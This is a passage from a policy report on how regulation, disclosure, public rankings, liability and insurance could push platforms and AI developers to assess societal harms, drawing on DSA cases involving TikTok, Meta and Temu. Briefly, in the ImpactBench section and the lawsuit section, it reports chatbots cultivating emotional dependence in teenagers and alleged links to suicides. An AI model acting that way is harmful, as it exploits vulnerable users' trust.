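| Copyright and other infringement | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On Facebook, three very different risks end up in tier 2. That could be correct if Meta works hardest on the worst material. But Watolla notes that Facebook's report doesn't give the severity and probability behind each tier, so readers can't tell what moved child abuse material from tier 5 to tier 2.

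The figures in the reports often don't help readers assess the risk. In the first quarter of 2025, Meta removed 4.6 million pieces of content from Facebook for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation, and its own detection found almost 96% of them. That percentage covers only the content Meta removed, so it doesn't show how much the company missed.

### TikTok and the wellbeing of minors

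TikTok's 2025 assessment includes the risk that teenagers spend too long on the app and lists safeguards against it, including screen-time limits, break reminders, parental controls, and restrictions on notifications to minors. Chapman and Steinberg looked for evidence that these work and found mostly totals. For example, TikTok reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025, and that over nine months it removed 20,766 videos about suicide and self-harm after users reported them. Neither number shows whether any teenager spent less time on the app or slept longer.

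TikTok's conclusions are equally hard to check. In a separate part of the assessment, on fundamental rights, the company rates the remaining risk as "Medium". ECNL (2026), a civil society organisation, found no substantive information about how TikTok arrived at that rating.

TikTok had much better evidence about screen time than it included in its published assessment. American states, school districts and families are suing several social media companies, and the lawsuits have made internal documents public. Chapman and Steinberg compared these documents with the assessment.

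The documents describe a randomised test in which TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. They also describe a limit on the tools' effect, with managers initially accepting a fall of no more than 5% in time spent on the app. The heaviest tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent over four hours a day on TikTok, and 5% of four hours is 12 minutes.

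TikTok also knew how many people used each tool. Between January 2024 and January 2025, 77% to 91% of users had the daily limit reminder, which is on by default. About 1.5% had turned on screen-time breaks, and between 0.7% and 1.8% had turned on sleep reminders. The published assessment makes these tools look equally important, despite the large difference in how many people had them on.

Some of the missing evidence would have helped the company. A reduction of ten minutes a day is a real effect, and few outside researchers could run an experiment on that scale. But publishing the result might also have led people to ask about the 5% limit.

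The documents are better evidence of what TikTok can measure than of how many teenagers it harms. Most concern American users, many are undated or older than the current tools, and the plaintiffs' experts chose what to quote before the companies had a full opportunity to reply. At least one figure also looks wrong. According to one expert, about 13% of American minors on TikTok, or nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. That would mean about 69 million minors used TikTok, close to the entire US population under 18.

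In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. According to IT-Online, TikTok had disregarded how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Internal documents show that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The Commission also doubted TikTok's safeguards, which "do not seem to effectively reduce" the risk, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*.

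TikTok called the findings inaccurate and pointed to its sleep reminders and other tools, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok accused of breaching EU digital safety rules*. It also argues that scientists disagree about screen time, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that it cited a 2025 UNICEF study which found "no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health". TikTok has a point, since the correlations between social media use and depression are weak. But a company can include the night-time figures in its assessment and still make this argument about what they mean.

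Meta's documents suggest that companies can predict how well a safeguard will work. Before launching an optional reminder to take a break, Meta estimated that 99% of teenagers would not use it. Chapman and Steinberg report that the estimate was accurate.

### Elections and "bad actors"

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the civil society organisations Liberties and EPD, examines how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate. It grades their reports from late 2025 on four criteria: whether they examine the platform's own design, how broadly they understand public debate, whether outsiders can check that the safeguards work, and how open the companies are about staff and consultation. Meta, Google and LinkedIn received no grade above "limited", the middle of five grades. Meta was graded "very weak" on whether outsiders can check its safeguards.

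The reviewers' main complaint is that companies blame "bad actors", such as foreign governments and organised disinformation campaigns, and treat their own ranking systems as neutral. Suppose a feed shows one party's posts 20% more often than another's because angry comments count as engagement. Nobody has broken a rule, so there is nothing to remove, and the effect may never appear in an assessment. The company could measure it by giving some users an unranked feed and comparing what the two groups see. Liberties and EPD found no such comparisons or baseline figures in the reports.

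These reviewers campaign for stronger rules, and they graded documents rather than the platforms' effects on voters. Romania's constitutional court annulled the results of an election after civil society groups accused TikTok of amplifying one candidate and the intelligence services alleged cyberattacks and influence operations. The Commission then opened proceedings over TikTok's recommender systems, including the risk of coordinated manipulation, and its rules on political advertising. TikTok faced this investigation into how it managed election risks even though, as the digital rights group EFF points out, its risk assessment had devoted eight pages to elections and civic discourse.

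### Auditors, regulators and outside researchers

The yearly audits have added less than one might expect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that in the first round, each platform and each auditor took its own approach, and that both the assessments and the audits contained few metrics. An auditor can establish that a company carried out an assessment and followed its own method, but without a common standard it is much harder to show that a risk rated "medium" should have been rated "high".

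The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, could help set a standard in its annual overview of risks. In the first edition, the Board lists what companies and civil society groups reported, and states that it isn't evaluating whether the companies complied. Watolla objects that the Board doesn't even ask which safeguards work. Liberties and EPD accept that a variety of formats was understandable at first, because a rigid template might have hidden problems nobody had thought of. But they worry that by the second round, companies could take the regulators' restraint as a sign that small procedural improvements are enough.

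According to AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), outside researchers started with much less information than the other parties. In December 2024 the European Commission (2024) was still consulting on the detailed rules for access to platforms' internal data, so research that uses this access is only beginning.

A public database has been available for longer, and platforms must file a short explanation there when they remove or restrict content. *TikTok, child safety, and the Digital Services Act* (Mutu and Pătraș, 2026) analysed 11.6 million entries from TikTok without having to ask the company for anything. Such entries show what a platform acted on, but not what it missed or how its feed affected anyone.

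### Fines and investigations

The clearest test of the duty to assess involved Temu, an online marketplace, which the Commission fined €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, describes the fine as the largest under the DSA up to then.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping, had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly examined whether its recommendations and paid influencers spread those products further. The Commission did not have to rely on Temu's account, because an independent organisation had bought products on the site for it. A very high percentage of the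 chargers failed basic safety tests.

In October the Commission accepted a plan in which Temu promises a risk analysis of its own service and "reliable metrics" for its safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Three weeks later the Commission preliminarily found that the safeguards were inadequate too.

A company therefore can't satisfy the law just by filing a report. But a smaller fine gives it less reason to assess risks. With a fine of about $200 million instead of the $600 million in the earlier example, skipping an assessment would have to raise the chance of a fine by 9 percentage points, not 3, before doing the assessment became cheaper than skipping it.

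Other cases are still open. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission criticised how Meta assesses and limits scam advertisements. Meta had identified the risk, but it stayed "largely unchanged" over four annual reports, so describing a risk every year evidently doesn't force a company to reduce it. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) recounts that the Commission called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary" in a separate case about children under 13. Meta can still contest these findings.

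The Commission has had the most success where harm is easy to demonstrate. A tester can buy a charger and show that it is dangerous, but has no equivalent way to show that public debate has weakened. The other fine that Jahangir mentions, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for failures of transparency. Neither fine was for harm to elections or mental health, although the TikTok case could lead to such a fine.

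### ChatGPT comes under the duty

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It will then have to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental wellbeing, among other things.

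This could close part of the gap in the AI Act, under which a developer can argue that emotional dependence isn't specific to advanced capabilities. But *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duty applies to ChatGPT's search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, about 3.5 times the threshold, but search is only part of how people use the chatbot. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may never search for anything. Another user might ask for a nearby divorce lawyer, which requires a search, and then spend an hour talking about the divorce. It is unclear whether OpenAI has to assess the effects of that conversation.

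### What carries over to AI developers

A developer that runs its own chatbot can, much like a platform, see how people use the product, choose the default settings and test changes on randomly selected users. Without more specific rules, its assessments will probably resemble TikTok's, which list many safeguards but give few figures on whether they work. Regulators could avoid this by asking, for every safeguard, how many people have it switched on and how those people differ from a randomly chosen group without it. The American documents suggest that large companies already collect such figures.

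Regulators can also use the Temu investigators' method on chatbots. They can open ordinary accounts, ask a chatbot thousands of questions about an election and compare the answers with the developer's assessment. This checks what the chatbot writes, but not what happens to its users later.

The comparison with platforms is much weaker when other companies build a model into their products. TikTok can turn on a screen-time limit for everyone, but the developer of a hiring model can't change the settings in an employer's screening tool. The developer may not see the results either. A law could require deployers to report results, but someone would have to combine the reports.

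Counting users doesn't work well for such models. If 5,000 recruiters use a tool to screen 5 million applicants, the tool has 5,000 users, far below the DSA's threshold. The applicants bear the harm, so a threshold for this kind of AI should count the people a system affects.

Enforcement may also be too slow for AI models. The Commission took 19 months from opening the Temu case to imposing the fine. Infinite scroll has lasted for years, but a developer may replace its model before a regulator finishes examining it. An order to correct that model's assessment would then be pointless, whereas an order to change the assessment method, like the one in Temu's plan, would also apply to the next model.

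## Reputation as an incentive

A developer can lose customers, recruits and political goodwill through bad publicity long before a regulator finishes an investigation. But this gives the developer a reason to assess its effects on society only if customers, or other people who matter to the company, see what it assessed, compare it with its competitors, care about the difference and act on it. Otherwise, a careful company gains little advantage over a careless one.

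### Why silence should look bad

One argument in economics is that companies will publish even unflattering findings when no law requires them to. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but can't lie about them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument at about the same time, and economists call the result unraveling.

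Suppose five developers have each studied how their chatbot affects public debate, and their results are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, where 100 is best. If nobody publishes, readers assume the average of 50 for everyone, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The three that remain silent now average 30, which gives the one with 50 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too, and readers can infer that the one still silent did worst.

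Real developers behave very differently. Their reporting on social impacts is sparse and often superficial, as Reuel and colleagues found.

### When readers can't interpret silence

Unraveling fails if a silent company might have nothing to report. *Test Design*, an economics paper, gives the example of a student on the job market who has written a research paper. If a journal rejects it, she can keep quiet, because employers can't tell whether she submitted it.

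Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985. Jiang (2025), in *Communication games between managers and market*, a set of lecture slides, explains the solution that he and later researchers developed. Let p be the probability that a company has no findings, μ the average result, and F(x) the probability that a result is x or lower. A company with findings publishes only those better than y, the value that readers give to silence, where y satisfies

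p(μ − y) = (1 − p) ∫ F(x) dx, with the integral running from the lowest possible result up to y.

Suppose half of all developers have no findings and results are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Readers can't tell developers that never looked from those hiding results, so they assign every silent developer the same score, y, which is about 41. That is the average for the whole silent group, which combines developers that never looked, whose results would average 50, with those hiding results that average about 21. Every developer with a result below 41 therefore does better by staying silent.

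The value of silence depends heavily on the share of developers that have findings. If 90% have them, silence is suspicious and worth only 24 points. If 10% have them, it is worth 49, almost the same as an average result. Few developers run long studies of AI's effects on loneliness or public debate, so the 10% case is probably closer to reality for these effects.

Publishing can also hurt developers, because competitors or plaintiffs can use the information, so some stay silent even if everyone knows they have findings. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, developers with results below 20 will keep them secret. Jiang adds that stronger competition can increase this harm and so reduce disclosure.

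*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a disincentive to issue warnings that is specific to AI. A developer that warns about a dangerous capability may also reveal how far its research has advanced, which can lead a competitor to invest sooner. The most advanced developers lose most from this, so they withhold warnings more often. In the model, a confidential channel can make each warning less likely to set off a race. This disincentive matters for warnings about cyberattacks or weapons, but a finding that a chatbot makes people lonely would reveal little about technical progress to competitors.

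### When a developer gains by not looking

A developer can still gain from running a study when readers are unsure who has findings. In the example where half of developers have no findings, readers will credit a developer with about 59 points on average if it runs a study and publishes only a good result, compared with 41 if it runs no study. If the study costs less than those roughly 17 extra points are worth, running it and hiding a bad result is the best strategy.

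But if bad findings always come out, readers can infer from silence that the developer didn't look, so they assume the average of 50. A developer that does look also gets 50 on average, but has to pay for the study. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the paradox this creates for regulators: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose".

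Large developers are somewhere between these two cases. They can hide many findings, but Meta's and TikTok's internal research became public through a leak and lawsuits. The risk of exposure makes studying societal risks less attractive, especially if a scandal harms a developer's reputation more than a good result helps it. A law that requires developers to publish their findings should therefore also require them to do the research.

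### What the public can see

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the most detailed public record of what developers disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each listed piece of information they disclosed. The average was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each.

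Companies earned 29% of the available points for "impact", but a company could earn all seven points without examining any harm to society. Six of the seven indicators concern which products use a model and who uses those products, and the seventh is an assessment of the model's benefits.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examined effects more directly, using more than 150 documents on the models of 13 organisations. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often AI causes harms, serious incidents or broader effects on society. For example, developers had warned about risks to entry-level workers but had published no research on the risk of abuse among the workers who supply their data. Partnership on AI warns that developers increasingly share information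 privately, which can't create public accountability.

Publishing more wouldn't necessarily help readers compare companies. Milgrom also analysed the case of a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman then reports the most favourable ones. A developer with twenty test results can put the best three in its announcement and the rest deep in a system card. Readers can compare companies more easily if someone other than the developers chooses which results to show.

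### A nutrition label for AI

The ImpactBench project launched a label of this kind in October 2026. According to MIT Media Lab's *ImpactBench* page, the label gives each model an overall grade, seven grades for avoiding harms such as flattery and unsafe advice, and seven for benefits such as learning and creativity. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) suggests that a parent could use the label to choose a homework helper, and a journalist could trace a grade back to the simulated conversations behind it.

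Those conversations contain information that a parent might well act on, but would miss by looking only at the overall grade. Overall, models were slightly more careful with simulated teenagers than with adults. But on one measure of emotional dependence, they were 20 percentage points more likely to use cues such as promising always to be there when talking with teenagers.

People have a selfish reason to read food labels, because they usually eat what they buy. But when an AI system harms society, most of the harm falls on people other than the user. Suppose a chatbot with 50 million users does $100 million of damage to public debate. If the damage is proportional to use, a user who leaves prevents about $2 of it, almost none of which would have fallen on her. She might still leave on principle, as some people pay more for fair-trade coffee. But she would first need to know about the damage,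 and the chatbot's label has no grade for effects on elections or the job market.

### Whether companies respond to scores

Public scoring has led companies to disclose more, at least for a time.

| Edition of the transparency index | Companies scored | Average score | Contacted companies that agreed to submit a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Not asked for one |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 74% |
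| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 30% |

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. This is good evidence that companies will publish more when someone asks them to and then ranks them, although the group of companies also changed between editions.

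The fall to 41 is weaker evidence that companies later became more secretive, because only 9 of the indicators stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several of the others stricter. The drop in participation reported on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) page is stronger evidence. Some companies also stopped publishing particular facts. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the energy and emissions from training its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it still came third.

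Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all placed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the bottom but have little reason to reach the top. If so, a ranking can get a company to do about as much as its main competitors, but won't get all of them to start assessing something none of them assesses.

### The July 2026 safety grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, covers companies' commitments and conduct as well as disclosure. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

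None of the six areas that the Future of Life Institute grades is specifically about effects on society. The closest is "Current Harms", where the best grade was a B− and two companies got an F. A new concern in that area was military use of AI, which several companies once banned and now seek contracts for.

Between editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI had shared the top grade of C+ in December 2025, according to an article on Magzter, so its C was a small decline. A panel's grades can shift for many reasons, so a change of half a grade is weak evidence of any real difference.

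More seriously, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

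These four companies also took the top four places in the ranking. When the leaders back away from their promises together, none of them loses its position, so a ranking puts little pressure on any of them to keep a costly promise. These promises concerned catastrophic risks, which get a great deal of attention. Publicity is unlikely to put more pressure on companies to keep a commitment to study AI's effects on loneliness or hiring, which get less.

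The index has had some influence on disclosure. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition. By July, several had also published fuller safety frameworks, but the grades may have had little influence on this, because legal deadlines in the EU and the United States were approaching.

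### Buyers, users, staff and legislators

Business customers seem the most likely to reward disclosure. The three highest-scoring companies on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. The four companies of this kind, including Amazon, average 68 points, compared with about 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap to business customers wanting to know about a model's training data and safeguards, because they take on some of its risks when they build products on it.

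The explanation is plausible but untested. One company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. Business customers mainly want to know about risks to themselves. An employer would ask whether a hiring model could get it sued, but has little reason to ask whether nine other employers are rejecting the same applicants.

There is less evidence that ordinary users respond to assessments. They do react to some things they notice themselves. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, for example, covert arguments made people less willing to keep using the chatbot. But Anthropic's researchers found that users tended to prefer potentially harmful conversations, so users' reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour.

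Employees know more than outsiders and are expensive to replace. A few have left OpenAI partly over limits on publishing research, but it is unclear whether their departures led the company to study or publish more.

Public scores may matter more as evidence for lawmakers than as advice to customers, because lawmakers can act on a score even if no customer does. Wan and colleagues report that the transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress drew on the 2023 edition of their index. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, earlier research on the psychological effects of chatbots, some of it from the MIT Media Lab, helped inspire a California law that protects children who use AI companions.

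### Rewards for paperwork

One objection to scoring is that it rewards good documents, whether or not there is good research behind them. Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for useless disclosures, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". They tightened the rules in 2025, but companies could still raise their scores without new research into how AI affects people's lives or work. After seeing their initial scores, companies clarified or added to their disclosures and gained almost 10 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19.

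The safety index has a similar limitation. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs, because they also cover governance, transparency and safety frameworks. A high score can show that a company is well organised, but customers may think it means the product is harmless.

Scores can also fail to reward candour. OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment or mental distress. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI discloses significantly more than Anthropic about effects on mental health, but their index has no indicator for the subject, and Anthropic scores 11 points higher overall. Publishing such estimates also exposes a company to critical articles about its figures, a risk it could avoid by never counting these users.

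An index can reduce this problem by giving points for publishing a result, good or bad, but then a harmful product can score well. ImpactBench runs its own tests on every model, so no developer can avoid a grade by staying silent. Such tests can measure how a model behaves in a conversation, but outsiders can't measure how many of a company's real users become dependent.

### Common forms and simultaneous publication

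A common template would at least make developers' own figures comparable. Partnership on AI calls for standards on environmental effects because developers report them differently. Its earlier report, *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, lists other information that a template could include, such as usage by region and sector, total time spent chatting, and indicators of effects on work. To make figures on emotional dependence comparable, developers would also have to use the same definition, period and method of counting users.

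Publishing results on the same day would protect candid developers. Suppose five developers find signs of strong attachment in 0.10%, 0.15%, 0.20%, 0.30% and 0.40% of their users. If the developer with 0.15% has 500 million users and publishes alone, the headline is that 750,000 people may be dependent on its chatbot. If all five publish together, that developer has the second-lowest rate. An independent organisation could collect the figures and release them only when all five have arrived.

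The developer with 0.40% would still have a reason to refuse, and readers could interpret its refusal only if they knew it had a figure. The template should therefore ask whether the developer has studied each effect. A false "no" is riskier than silence because a leaked document can expose the lie. If developers answered honestly, readers would know which ones have findings, and unraveling could begin among those developers.

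The question could also discourage new studies, since a developer that truthfully answers "no" would get the benefit of the doubt. An index could prevent this by treating an unstudied effect as a poor result, the opposite of the Canadian questionnaire's rule for unknown risks. If it gave 20 points instead of 50 for "no", a developer that expects an average result would gain 30 points by doing the study, even if it had to publish whatever it found. Small developers may not be able to afford such research, so the rule should apply only to companies above a certain size.

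## Financial incentives: liability, insurance, taxes, purchasing and funding

A poor grade may cost a developer little if few customers see it, but lawsuits, insurance premiums, taxes and lost contracts cost it money whether or not customers read the grade. The threat of losing money can lead a developer to study its model's effects on society. It can also lead the developer only to avoid blame, and the cheapest way to do that may be not to study those effects.

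In the earlier example, a $5 million assessment left society $95 million better off and the developer $18 million worse off. As a rough test, an incentive would change the developer's decision only if it were worth more than $18 million and the developer earned it by assessing, even if the findings were bad.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Someone who sues a company for negligence usually has to prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law recognises her loss. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L.

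Courts rarely calculate whether a precaution would cost less than the harm it would prevent, but the calculation shows how liability could reward assessment. Skipping a $5 million assessment that would prevent $100 million of expected harm would be negligent if a court counted all of that harm. If the court counted only the $2 million that identifiable people could prove, skipping the assessment would be reasonable, because it would cost more than the harm counted.

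Causation is a further obstacle. The plaintiff normally has to show that the product more likely than not caused her injury, which the asthma patients near the chemical plant couldn't do. Courts have occasionally relaxed the rule. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES sue its manufacturers for damages in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't find out who had made the pills. A court could use the same rule to divide responsibility among the developers of five chatbots that together distort public debate. But the women had a diagnosis and could name the drug, so they lacked only the manufacturer's name, whereas someone suing over harm to public debate would first have to show that chatbots had damaged it.

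In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims of AI to prove causation. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, and the European Parliament declined to challenge that decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

A plaintiff also needs standing, the right to bring the case. US federal courts require a concrete injury that is particular to the plaintiff, was caused by the defendant, and could be remedied by a judgment. Harm to an interest she shares equally with every other citizen is normally not enough. The bookkeeper could sue over her own lost interview, but not over the public's interest in equal access to work. Since societal harm is damage to a shared interest of this kind, the rule normally bars suits over harm that is purely societal. Some state courts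 and other countries have looser requirements.

### Deaths and ten-dollar losses

Liability works best when a product injures an identifiable person. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers another lawsuit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. These are allegations, and causation will be hard to prove because suicide usually has several causes. But each death has a known date, a family that can sue and often a record of the conversations, and a jury could award millions.

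Lawsuits may have encouraged AI developers to measure some of their products' effects on users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Two months later, the company published estimates of how many users show signs of distress or emotional attachment. The suit may not have prompted the estimates, but a company that expects more such suits has good reason to want those figures.

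Suppose a chatbot does $100 million of damage, spread evenly over ten million people. Each loses $10, and filing a case in a US federal court costs $405, so hardly anyone would sue alone. But a class action could combine the claims, and a law firm that expected a quarter of the $100 million would take the case, so the small size of each loss is not the main obstacle.

When an AI system does a small amount of harm to each of many people, the main obstacle to suing is showing who was harmed. If a company overcharges ten million customers by $10 each, its billing records identify them, but no record identifies the people harmed when its chatbot makes public debate worse. A class action doesn't solve this problem, because the US Supreme Court held in 2021 that every member of a class must have a concrete injury to recover damages in federal court.

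Contracts can also make it harder for users to hold companies liable. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that software companies disclaim liability in terms that customers have to accept, a practice that courts stopped allowing for physical products. A disclaimer would not bind the bookkeeper, because she never accepted any terms.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but concludes that it can't realistically address structural harms or those with long causal chains, such as misinformation and election interference. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argue more broadly that existing legal doctrine is poorly equipped for society-wide risks from AI and that governments should oversee the technology before harm occurs.

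Courts could compensate for the missing plaintiffs by raising damages in the cases that succeed. If victims recover only 2% of the harm, multiplying each award by 50 would restore the full incentive to prevent it. Weil similarly suggests awarding punitive damages in smaller "near miss" cases that reveal the danger of a disaster too large for any company to pay for. But the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. A large multiplier would also make internal studies more dangerous to developers in court, so it might make developers more careful about their products but more reluctant to study them.

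### Suits by states, and credit for looking

A state can sue on behalf of its whole population. Consumer protection laws often let it collect a penalty for each violation without having to show what any one resident lost. Dozens of states have sued Meta, and CBS News reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The 1998 tobacco settlement shows how much such suits can achieve. The largest US cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, publish internal documents and fund a foundation for research and education about smoking. The states had sued largely to recover the cost of treating smokers, which they could find in their own budgets, and they had decades of research linking smoking to disease. A state that sued a chatbot's developer over falling trust in elections would have no such expense to recover and no comparable research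 linking chatbots to the decline.

Legislators could also lower damages for companies that assess their products in good faith. The assessment in the example had a 10% chance of adding $50 million to a later judgment. If the law limited that addition to $10 million for these companies, the expected cost would fall from $5 million to $1 million. A developer that previously turned down a free study would now accept it, because the $2 million gain would exceed the expected cost. If it had to pay for the study and delay its release, it would still lose $14 million.

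A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 goes further and gives companies a defence if they discover a violation through their own testing. Such rules reduce the compensation victims receive. The alternative is to increase damages for companies that never assessed the risks. If a court added the same $50 million when a company could not show an assessment, assessing risks would carry no legal disadvantage, and victims would be no worse off.

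Both rules require courts to distinguish a serious study from a token one. A court could ask whether the company registered its method beforehand, reported the results to a regulator and acted on them. Neither rule affects harm for which nobody sues.

### How premiums could reward assessment

Liability insurance turns the risk of lawsuits into a yearly premium. If an insurer expects a developer to face $20 million of claims a year and adds a quarter for costs and profit, the premium is $25 million. If a $5 million assessment then leads to changes that halve the expected claims, the premium should fall to $12.5 million, and the assessment pays for itself within a year.

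This works only if the insurer can tell that the risk has fallen. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. A developer insured on those terms would still pay $25 million after halving its claims, whereas without insurance it would have saved $10 million. Insurance priced this way can therefore weaken the incentive to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard.

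In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), an employee of an AI insurance company, argues that insurance reduces risk when insurers' efforts to reduce losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect its practices, refuse cover or pay for safety research. In the historical cases Trout reviews, some insurers spread good practice, while others encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

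An insurer needs records of past losses to set a price that rewards safety. If ten developers have each gone three years without a major claim, the insurer has 30 years of experience in total. By the rule of three, the chance of a major claim could still be as high as 10% a year for each developer. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that for years most cyber incidents stayed secret because companies didn't have to report them, and that the same is true of many AI incidents. They therefore prefer mandatory reporting, which would also help insurers.

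Insurers also need claims to be reasonably independent of one another. An insurer might cover 1,000 employers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million discrimination claim. If their hiring tools are unrelated, it can expect about ten claims a year and will seldom see more than 20. If every tool uses the same model, it may have no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. Claims average $10 million a year in both cases, but an ordinary insurance business relies on each year's claims being fairly close to the average. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified shared dependence on a few underlying models as the one new obstacle to insuring AI.

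An insurer therefore has a reason that no single employer has to find out whether its customers all use the same model. But the overlap matters to the insurer only if it leads to claims. If ten employers lawfully reject the same bookkeeper, the insurer pays nothing. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make the general point that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a premium reflects only what the customer may have to pay.

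### What insurers have done since 2025

Many insurers have so far tried to avoid covering AI risks. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest clause excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). The definition of generative AI quoted in *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* (Big "I") covers any trained system that can "create content or responses", which would include a language model that ranks job applicants.

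*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) names W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance among the companies that have filed their own exclusions. How many policies will contain them is less clear. A lawyer told Jergler in July that insurers were still deciding. By October, John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, was warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

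Excluding AI from an insurance policy settles who pays, but it also removes the insurer's reason to learn about the risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes these exclusions as a "market exit" with no clear way back. They change little for harm to society. General liability policies never paid for a loss of trust in elections, for example, because no court could order a policyholder to pay for one.

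A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured companies against declining model performance since 2018, and Leung and colleagues list newer products for false output, copyright claims and deepfakes. An employee of one specialist start-up, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether these insurers' checks will reduce harm or become box-ticking.

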